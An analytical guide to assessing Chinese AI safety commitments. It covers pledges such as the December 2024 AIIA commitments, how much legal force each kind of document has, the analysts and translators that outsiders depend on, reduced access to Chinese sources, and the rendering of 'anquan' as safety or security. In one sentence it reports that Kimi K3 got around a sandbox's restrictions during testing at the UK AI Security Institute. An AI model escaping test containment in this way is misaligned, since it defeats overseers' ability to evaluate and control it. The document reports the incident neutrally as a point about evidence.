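# Assessing Chinese AI governance and safety commitments from public sources

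## What Chinese companies and government bodies have promised

Since 2023, Chinese AI developers and government bodies have announced many commitments on AI safety. A commitment here means a public statement by a company or government body that it will do something about AI safety, whether or not the statement is legally binding. In July 2026, for example, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China was improving its laws and norms to keep AI "safe, secure and controllable", according to the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The most important industry commitment is a six-point pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024.

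Analysts abroad pay most attention to commitments on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The risks these models carry, called frontier risks, are help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks and loss of human control. Commitments on frontier AI are hard to check from outside. Beijing relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, as Reuters explained in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Standard, 2026). It has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which the US developer Anthropic has advocated. Outsiders therefore have to rely on published texts, company disclosures, official records, models that anyone can run, and statements in interviews or to the press. Checking is also harder because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety"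 and "security".

### The bodies and companies involved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI services for the public. Before launching such a service, a company must complete a filing (备案), in which the authorities assess and register the service. Companies take the CAC seriously. The Standard reported that in 2023 they held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and that several major products came out once the rules took effect that August.

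TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. It writes the country's AI security standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, which was first published in September 2024 and lists AI risks with recommended countermeasures. In March 2026 it set up a working group solely for AI safety. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing had handled most AI safety work, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

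The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) works through two other bodies. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry that tests models and publishes benchmarks. The other is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body whose secretariat is run by CAICT. The AIIA had 1,439 member organisations in early 2026, according to *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

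The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network launched in February 2025 during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that the founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University, CAICT and several state-backed laboratories, and that the network claimed government backing which no official had yet publicly endorsed. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, one of those founding laboratories, chairs the new TC260 working group, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The same article reports that in July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks.

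Some of these organizations are closely linked. CAICT runs the AIIA secretariat, belongs to CnAISDA and has an official among the vice-chairs of TC260's working group. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general. Announcements in different organizations' names can therefore come from the same office, and counting each as a separate sign of concern will give too high a total.

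Six developers come up again and again:

- DeepSeek is a start-up that released the reasoning model R1.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models.
- Tencent, the games and messaging company, makes Hunyuan.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and often signs pledges through its cloud company, Volcano Engine.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models.
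- Moonshot is the start-up behind Kimi. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it the largest open model in the world according to Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

China Daily named R1, Qwen, Hunyuan-Large and Kimi among the open-weight models that have helped China narrow the gap with the leading closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. They can also modify it and pass it on, and a developer's promise to monitor its own service has little effect on copies running on other people's servers.

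### How much force each kind of document has

News reports tend to describe all sorts of Chinese documents as "rules". Some bind companies and others are little more than suggestions. In descending order of legal force:

1. Laws, which the national legislature passes. China has no comprehensive AI law, although the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* noted. The revised Cybersecurity Law does contain a clause on AI. It signals attention from legislators and creates no new duties for developers, on the reading in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.
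2. Departmental regulations, which ministries and agencies issue and companies must obey. An example is the regulation on AI companions, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes: providers need parental consent for users under 14 and may not offer virtual partners to minors.
3. National standards, which set technical requirements. Most are voluntary unless a regulator relies on them or the state makes them mandatory. TC260 has been drafting one on how to classify and grade AI applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.
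4. Technical guidance, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework itself. The latest version, 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.
5. Party or state policy statements, which tell officials and industry where policy is heading. In May 2026 the CAC, the MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, published guidelines on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.
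6. Industry pledges, such as the AIIA commitments of December 2024. Companies sign voluntarily and face no legal penalty under the pledge if they fall short.
7. Company statements. Alibaba, for instance, published a report on its alignment measures (how it trains models to behave as intended), its red-teaming and its content screening, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* covered.
8. Think-tank reports, which offer analysis and advice. A CAICT report accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but gave the risk a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.
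9. Expert draft laws, which scholars write on their own initiative and which have no official standing. The best example is the AI Model Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

A policy statement that binds no company may still decide what officials regulate next. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee, linked AI safety to national security, and by February 2025 the government had added AI risks to its revised National Emergency Response Plan, as Concordia AI pointed out. Technical guidance can have a similar use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's updates to maintain its influence while it holds off on new binding law. But the guidance can be thin. For the risk that criminals build malicious models from open ones, version 2.0 of the Framework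 only recommends strengthening the assessment of how security flaws spread from such models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, found that unsatisfying but thought it significant that the drafters had acknowledged the risk at all.

Reuters described the May 2026 document on agents as "rules" that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led body, calls it guidelines and part of a campaign to spread AI through the economy. "Guidelines" is the safer word. If the duties become binding, it will probably be through the mandatory national standard on agent safety that China has begun to draft, according to The Standard.

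Expert drafts are easy to mistake for state commitments because they look like bills, but their clauses only show what some Chinese lawyers would like to see. By 2026, at least three groups of legal scholars had their own drafts. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the groups, has argued that China is moving towards updating many existing laws, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

### The pledges in order

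The series starts outside China, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. Companies were meant to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed one (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

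Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. Two other Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, have joined since. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, includes all three among the companies that agreed to the commitments but have not yet published a safety framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot are not on the list. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* named twelve developers with a published policy of this kind, none of them Chinese. AI Frontiers concluded that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but noted that compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

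Chinese industry got its own text on 24 December 2024, when 17 companies signed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). The overlap with Seoul is considerable, though Seoul puts more weight on risk thresholds. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts, and a signatory promises to do the following:

1. Name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team and manage risks from development through to deployment. The company defines its own risk baselines and takes "appropriate" safety measures when it open-sources a model.
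2. Have specialists red-team models before release or update. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. Protect training data against poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt examples, and encrypt operational data so that models do not leak trade secrets or private information.
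4. Monitor the software and hardware on which AI systems run, stage regular mock break-ins and keep an emergency plan with clear responsibilities.
5. Disclose its safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Research the risks of new applications such as agents and embodied AI (chiefly robots), including bias and "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

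The list is broad, but most of it lets signatories set their own standards. For example, each company picks its own baselines. The list does not mention biological or chemical weapons, and the testing promise singles out only ordinary commercial areas. Still, Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. CAICT later asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations.

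The signatories were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The English version calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and MiniMax "Shanghai Xiyu", so readers could easily miss them. Of the six developers introduced above, only Moonshot is missing from the first list.

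On 26 July 2025, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT and representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions presented the next text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference. Five of its seven commitments repeat the AIIA text almost word for word. In the revised research commitment, signatories promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios, which is closer to the usual worries about weapons and cyberattacks. The drafters dropped the earlier phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, so the newer text is, if anything, vaguer on loss of control. The seventh commitment is new and covers international cooperation, public education and skills training. CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing. It published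 the text without a list of signatories, and who joined is disputed.

In 2026 the focus of the pledges shifted to AI agents. Concordia AI reported that 13 companies signed a set of agent safety commitments, led by the AIIA, in early February, but it did not name the companies or give the text. SESEC's account of the AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February does not mention the commitments, although it covers a new initiative on "green" AI and six research outputs in some detail. The only evidence that the commitments exist is therefore one secondary source, though a generally careful one, and their content remains unclear.

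A July 2026 pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data is better documented. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported that the China Internet Association released it and that the first signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies. The pact is a privacy pledge and has little bearing on frontier risks.

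The latest collective pledge is the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which 20 organisations led by CAICT released on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The 20 include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Four (shared infrastructure, compatibility between systems, use in traditional industries, and wide access) are more about growing the market for agents than making them safe. The others cover trust and verification, cybersecurity, internal oversight and user protection. The founding companies also agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public, but the summary mentions no requirement to test an agent before release.

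Government bodies also made promises over the same period, mostly in more general terms. Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that China would "not engage in reckless international competition" in AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference judged that the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 had detailed safety proposals but no clear route to implementation. China and 85 other countries endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026, which included no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the CAC proposed an international initiative on common standards, data protection and safety measures for agents.

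Individual companies have also acted. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026, and a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Kimi for offensive hacking in October. These measures are narrower than the collective pledges and often easier to check, because each concerns one company and one product or department.

### Four levels of a commitment

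It helps to sort the evidence for any commitment into four levels: announced, written into internal rules, carried out, and effective in reducing risk. Evidence for one level does not prove the next, since a company can sign a pledge and do nothing more, or do a great deal and still reduce risk only slightly. The promise to test models before release, which appears in both the AIIA text and the July 2025 Framework, shows how large the gaps between levels can be.

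That DeepSeek announced the promise is beyond serious doubt. Its name is on the AIIA list, and the wording is public.

To make the promise part of its internal rules, the company would have to forbid releasing any model before a red team has reported, and ideally name a person who can stop the release. CAICT sought roughly this kind of evidence when it asked signatories about their safety teams and datasets. A published safety framework would also count. The AIIA signature does not, since a public affairs department could arrange it without any engineer changing how they work.

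Evidence that a company kept the promise has to concern a particular model and a test run before its release. In September 2026, Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reported DeepSeek's statement that it conducts safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development. This goes further than a signature because it describes what the company does now, but it is DeepSeek's own claim, and Mint gives no model, date or result. A dated report on a named model would be much stronger evidence, particularly if an outside laboratory had run some of the tests.

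The testing may not reduce risk. A red team can miss a danger, or managers can read its report and release the model anyway. Concordia AI reported that when CAICT tested coding models, most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. That is discouraging about the industry as a whole, but it is little evidence about any one signatory, because CAICT has usually published its results without company names.

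Bad results after release do not prove that a company skipped its tests. In August 2026, according to researchers cited by The Standard, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at the UK AI Security Institute. Moonshot may have tested the model thoroughly and missed this behaviour, found it and judged it acceptable, or never looked for it. Good results are also inconclusive. A model may refuse dangerous requests because the CAC's content rules pushed its developer to train it that way, even if the pre-release red team contributed nothing.

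## Who does the assessing

Few people outside China read the pledges and regulations in Chinese. Most depend on a small set of research groups, translators and think tanks, which differ in whom they can talk to and whom they write for.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI published a newsletter about every two weeks in the autumn of 2026. It also writes an annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*. The spring 2024 edition had 107 slides and included a count of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July with a companion website. Five days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it uses to evaluate models itself.

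Concordia's staff work in China and deal with Chinese institutions directly. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its senior managers, handles its engagement with the United Nations, the global AI summits and "Track II" dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from different countries), according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Kwan Yee Ng*. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker who is also affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile, *Brian Tse* (2025). Both profiles call Concordia a "social enterprise". That label does not show who funds the research, which is worth finding out before relying on Concordia's judgements.

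Concordia also has a conflict of interest. It wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Lab, and it is one of the main sources foreigners use to judge that lab. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, spoke at Concordia's forum during the 2026 conference and chairs the TC260 group whose standards Concordia reports on. As a Beijing group that needs officials and companies to come to its events, Concordia also has a reason to word criticism gently.

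Still, Concordia does publish unwelcome results. In August 2026 it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Its summaries of documents are usually easy to check against the Chinese text, but its opinion of Shanghai AI Lab's work needs a second source.

### Researchers who interview and travel

The Carnegie Endowment in Washington runs a China AI Initiative, co-directed by Scott Singer (Singer and Munga, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The initiative combines Chinese-language sources with fieldwork. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents for their study of CnAISDA, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Guest worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think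 tank that studies Chinese AI policy.

Interviews can reveal things that no official document states, such as how an organisation came about and who pushed for it, but they are hard for others to check. Singer and colleagues write that CnAISDA's experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks. That may well be right, but a reader cannot repeat the conversations, and Chinese experts who agree to talk to American researchers are probably keener on cooperation than those who refuse.

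Carnegie says it takes no institutional positions on policy, so its papers give their authors' views. Singer, for example, described a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) replied that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The China Media Project studies Chinese media and official language, so it is quick to notice censorship, while Carnegie's researchers pay more attention to the scientists and advisers who worry about catastrophe. Both can read the same document accurately and form different impressions of it.

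The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, part of a New York non-profit, also sends people to observe firsthand. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes what three of the center's contributors saw at the 2026 World AI Conference. Such visits help them pick up new themes and meet company staff, but visitors to a trade fair mostly see what the exhibitors want them to see.

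### Translators and newsletters

ChinAI is a newsletter of translations by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Some readers pay voluntarily, but everyone gets the same issues. Readers vote on what he translates. In the issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding explained that readers had chosen a CAICT report on AI safety over an article he preferred, about people who resist AI. He translated the first half, promised notes on the second, and asked for volunteers to help with the full report. A Chinese document's chances of appearing in English can therefore depend on a reader vote and on how much time one academic has.

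Ding adds his own commentary, which is often valuable. For instance, the CAICT report mentioned a game of Chinese chess between DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and he thought CAICT had confused Chinese chess with ordinary chess. When the report warned about KawaiiGPT, a tool for hackers, he cited an analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming. Anyone who quotes ChinAI should separate CAICT's claims from Ding's.

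DigiChina, at Stanford University, translates policy documents and asks specialists to comment on major events. Its *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* has five commentators, one of whom, Samm Sacks, attended the conference in person. Two of the five are from Trivium China and Eurasia Group, firms that sell advice on politics and policy. Companies pay such firms to predict regulation, which gives the firms' analysts a practical reason to be accurate, but these clients care more about market access than about whether a safety test works.

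Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates Chinese documents and maintains AGORA, a searchable collection of AI laws, standards and other governance texts from several countries. AGORA is useful for finding documents, but its summaries don't replace the originals. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force, translates mainly military writing, and its main readers are in the armed forces. It has also published on China's wider science system, which can help readers understand the institutions behind a policy.

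A newer entrant is the China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly digest of government filings, standards, laboratory releases and industry news published by the Safe AI Forum, a US charity that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. In *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, the forum complains that people often discuss coordination with China using an incomplete or outdated picture.

### Security think tanks and campaigners

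Several organisations write mainly for people who worry about China as a rival. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), opens with the claim that Chinese AI systems "pose a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". CNAS describes itself as bipartisan and says it names all its donors on its website each year. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute writes for a similar audience. The Australian government set it up and partly funds it through the defence department.

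A security think tank may be quicker to report a missing safeguard than to report one that a company has quietly added. Organisations that exist to promote cooperation, such as the Safe AI Forum and to some extent Concordia, have the opposite temptation, because their work makes more sense if Chinese institutions are serious about safety. Neither motive makes a finding wrong, but it helps to know which result the assessor would have preferred.

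The Future of Life Institute is a US non-profit advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety. It wants stricter rules for both American and Chinese developers, and in 2023 it called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

### When ten articles are one source

*China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025), a guide by volunteers for readers who mostly do not know Chinese, gives a rough idea of how few sources the English-language discussion relies on. It lists entries roughly in order of relevance, and a Concordia publication comes first in the sections on broad AI policy, standards, model evaluation, AI ethics, safety funding and international governance. On the expert draft AI laws, every analysis it recommends comes from Concordia, DigiChina, ChinAI or the newsletter Geopolitechs.

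The same people also appear in several of these sources. Gabriel Wagner, one of the list's compilers, now co-writes Concordia's briefs. Saad Siddiqui, another compiler, wrote or co-wrote two of the ChinAI issues on the list. The compilers thanked Ding and Oliver Guest for comments. Singer and Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This overlap is normal in a small field and probably helps specialists catch each other's mistakes. But it makes agreement between Concordia, ChinAI and Carnegie weaker confirmation than agreement between three groups that had never exchanged drafts.

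Repeating the same source adds even less. Suppose ten articles quote CSET's English translation of China's security standard for generative AI. Wagner and colleagues warn that CSET translated an early draft, which differs from the final standard. If the drafters later changed the quoted clause, all ten articles are wrong about the standard. Checking the final Chinese text is more useful than finding all ten.

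A study of Chinese government websites shows how this happens. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) measured how many of the sites people abroad could open, and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported his results. A Korean article based on the Post's report, Kim's *'인터넷 역만리장성' 쌓는 중국*, put access from Hong Kong and Taiwan below 50%, although Brussee's figures were 66.4% and 64.9%. In Italy, Il Giornale's *Il Great Firewall inverso* wrongly credited the Post with testing the sites itself. Someone who found all three articles might think two teams had measured access, when the only measurements were Brussee's.

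An assessor can avoid counting the same evidence more than once by tracing each article back to the original document or test and counting only that. Two independent translations of the same Chinese text help check the English wording, but they count as only one source on whether a company kept its promise.

### What has closed, and when

All these organisations depend on material from China, and some of it has become harder to reach. The main dated cases fall in 2022 and 2023:

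- Wind, China's leading provider of financial data, began to cut foreign access in 2022, according to MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* (2024), a study from a research institute in Berlin.
- Anhui province has blocked foreign visitors from its government websites consistently since October 2022, according to Brussee.
- CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, restricted foreign subscribers in the spring of 2023. CSET, in *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, confirmed that it had received notice of changes to its access that March.
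- Qichacha, a database of company records, has asked visitors for a Chinese phone number since April 2023. By that July its competitor Tianyancha opened only from mainland internet addresses, as The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported.
- The Supreme People's Court has blocked visitors from outside mainland China from its Chinese-language site since September 2023, according to Brussee.

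Brussee made the most systematic measurement of access to Chinese government websites. In November 2025 he tried to open all 13,508 official sites through home internet connections in 14 places, with three attempts per site. From Shanghai, 91.3% opened normally. Outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, fewer than half did. Only about 10% of the sites were deliberately blocking foreigners. Most of the other failures were time-outs, which he attributes largely to poor connections into China. A time-out also prevents an analyst abroad from reading the site, but it is no evidence that anyone is hiding something.

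The blocking may have spread since then. Li (2026), in *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, reported in June that the websites of the Central Party School and three ministries no longer opened from many places abroad. Li writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Communist Party, and does not name the technical specialists she relies on. Brussee's results make her report plausible, but it needs confirmation.

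The Chinese government never publishes some documents. MERICS found that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its top-level documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. Disclosure of documents on science and innovation began to fall after 2017, and MERICS reported that the science ministry had not released its five-year technology plan for 2021–2025. The number of published court judgments fell by 63% between 2020 and 2022. Laws and regulations are easier to get because companies have to read them to comply. AI poses a further problem because the disclosure rules do not cover party bodies, and MERICS counts the CAC as one.

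It is less certain why the databases closed, though the three explanations offered are compatible. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on Chinese data, including work by CSET and CNAS, had alarmed Beijing. CNAS's head of research repeated the claim in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) and argued that the closures made both countries less safe. CSET researchers, writing in TIME, called their own work "accurate, balanced, and responsible". Both institutions had a stake in the dispute. The China Project pointed instead to rules on exporting data that the CAC began to enforce in September 2022. Brussee found that local officials face penalties for leaks but none for blocking foreigners, so they have a reason to block access even without an order from Beijing.

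China used to be far more closed than it is now. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) quotes the American journalist Edgar Snow, who had met Mao and still found in 1962 that the gaps in what foreigners knew "seem limitless". It also cites the historian Odd Arne Westad, who judged in 2023 that insight into Beijing's decisions was harder to get than at any time in 50 years. Today's analysts have lost good tools, but they can still read thousands of official pages and download models.

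### Keeping copies

Pages also disappear after publication. MERICS found that 22% of links to policy documents stopped working within two years, mostly because websites were rebuilt or became inaccessible. In about 2% of cases, the site still worked but the document had been removed. A dead link to an AI pledge is therefore weak evidence that the company or ministry has withdrawn the pledge.

Silent editing is harder to spot. After foreign researchers used population data from Xinjiang as evidence of human rights violations, at least three local governments there took down the reports and later put them back without the sensitive sections. Only someone with the earlier version could see what they had removed.

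For this reason, careful analysts save a document on the day they first cite it, usually with the Wayback Machine, a public web archive that dates each copy. Brussee used its records to establish when Anhui's block began. He also cites a copy from 13 November 2025 of a notice on Aiqicha, another company database, that the site does not support access from outside mainland China. Wagner and colleagues put archived copies beside many of their Chinese links and mark one page, on CAICT's model evaluations, as "failed to archive".

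Websites that block foreign visitors will usually block foreign archives such as the Wayback Machine too, so someone with a mainland connection may have to save the page as a file. The copy should be of the Chinese original and include its web address, the date it was saved and any label marking it as a draft. With only an English translation, a reader cannot tell whether a later change came from the ministry or the translator.

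## Translating Chinese safety terms

The hardest choice in translating a Chinese commitment is usually whether to render *anquan* (安全) as "safety" or "security", a distinction its writers did not have to make. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, writes that English speakers use "safety" for preventing harm in general, as in aviation, and "security" when they fear an attacker. The center was responding to the British government's recent decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which it feared reflected a narrower view of the risks. The change is hard to convey in Chinese because 安全 fits both names.

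### One phrase, three translations

Translators have rendered 人工智能安全, which combines "artificial intelligence" with *anquan*, as "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI safety/security", even for documents from the same office. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) used "security" for a paper by CAICT, while Jeffrey Ding at ChinAI used "safety/security" for CAICT's 2025 report. Concordia AI translated the title of the December 2024 pledge as "AI Safety Commitments", but two issues later its newsletter described new national standards as "AI security standards". The second choice is easy to defend because the standards' Chinese titles begin with 网络安全技术, "cybersecurity technology", as CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) shows.

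Readers are likely to associate "AI safety" with models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, up to loss of human control, and "AI security" with hackers, stolen models or national defence. "Safety/security" is clumsy, but it shows that the Chinese term could mean either.

Translating 安全 as only "safety" or only "security" can mislead. In DigiChina's translation, the passage on the "security implications" of AI mentions Asimov's three laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking, which most English readers would associate with safety. MIRI, a US group that warns of human extinction from AI, collected encouraging statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one quotation, China supports coordination on "AI development, security, and governance". In the next, from July 2025, it wants "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Someone reading the two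 in order might think that Beijing had moved from security to safety, but the Chinese word is 安全 both times.

### How translators decide

The list of risks in a document is usually the best guide to whether a term means "safety" or "security". In February 2024 TC260 published technical requirements for generative AI services, and its own English title for them uses "security". CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), mostly uses "safety" instead. CSET explained that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. The translation uses "security risks" where the requirements cover malware and biological or chemical weapons.

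The requirements treat 29 of the list's 31 risks as kinds of "illegal and unhealthy information", which a reader would not guess from either word. The China Media Project pointed out that the national standard that followed puts violations of "core socialist values" first. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample test questions, which treats Taiwan's democratization as a matter of "undermining national unity". Meeting the standard mainly shows that a company controls what its model writes.

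The issuing body is a weaker clue. Graylin and colleagues report that people close to China's regulators told one of them that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Another co-author found that Shanghai AI Lab increasingly treats it as an engineering problem that requires testing throughout a model's development. "Safety" is therefore a better first guess for a paper from the lab than for a notice from the CAC. But guesses based on the issuer can be wrong, since TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and its AI Safety Governance Framework still covers loss of human control over advanced systems.

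When a document's authors have mixed affiliations, nearby terms help a translator choose between "safety" and "security". The CAICT report that Ding translated had four authors, whose affiliations included the AIIA and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The police connection suggests "security", but the report also warns of 价值对齐失效, which Ding translates as "value alignment lapses", meaning that a model's values or goals no longer match what people intended. That is a safety concern, so "safety/security" is a sensible compromise.

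The right translation is clearer in other cases. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), two scholars of Marxism writing in a Chinese university journal, put 人工智能安全 beside 全球安全倡议 (Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative) and 共同安全 ("common security"), so "AI security" is plainly the better translation there. The word directly before 安全 also often determines the translation, as in 数据安全 (data security) and 国家安全 (national security).

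### Official and unofficial English

An official English version is worth looking for because it shows how the issuer wants foreigners to understand the document. Geopolitechs, for example, attached the bilingual edition of TC260's Framework 2.0 to its article about the framework. But official translations are no more consistent than others. TC260 used "security" in the English title of its February 2024 requirements and "safety" in that of its Framework seven months later. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a section on "the governance of AI safety" but elsewhere calls for technical standards in "security, industry and ethics".

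Unofficial English versions of the Action Plan already differ in the first paragraph. In the ministry's English version, AI *is* "an international public good that benefits humanity". In the translation in Sinocism (2025), a newsletter on Chinese politics, AI "can also serve as" one. A copy on an Italian website, credited to the state news agency Xinhua as *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses "can also be an international public product". Another English text credited to Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses "public good" without "can", though the credit may apply only to the Chinese original. Comparing the English versions will not show whether Beijing wrote that AI is a public good or that it can be one, but Sinocism gives the address of the Chinese text on the central government's website.

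English versions may also be out of date. In October and November 2025, CSET published translations of two draft standards from April 2024. China had finalised both standards in April 2025, but as of December 2025 CSET had not found a public copy of either final text. Its translations of the superseded drafts were the best English versions available.

### One pledge in two languages

CnAISDA's July 2025 commitments framework is unusually good for comparing Chinese and English terms because CAICT published the two versions together. Several phrases changed in translation.

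| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全承诺 | safety/security commitments | "Security and Safety Commitments" |
| 安全治理 | safety/security governance | "safety, security and governance" |
| 获得社会信任 | gain society's trust | "gaining the trust of the international community" |
| 进行红队测试 | carry out red-team tests | "rigorously test" |
| 以高水平安全 | with high-level safety/security | "high-level security and safety measures" |

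Most of these changes make the pledge sound stronger or broader. The Chinese has no equivalent of "rigorously", so a critic who accused a signatory of failing to test rigorously would be relying on a word found only in the English. The Chinese commitment on international cooperation concerns the governance of AI safety, while the English can be read as covering AI governance in general. The drafters sought the trust of society, but the translator changed this to the trust of the international community, perhaps with foreign readers in mind.

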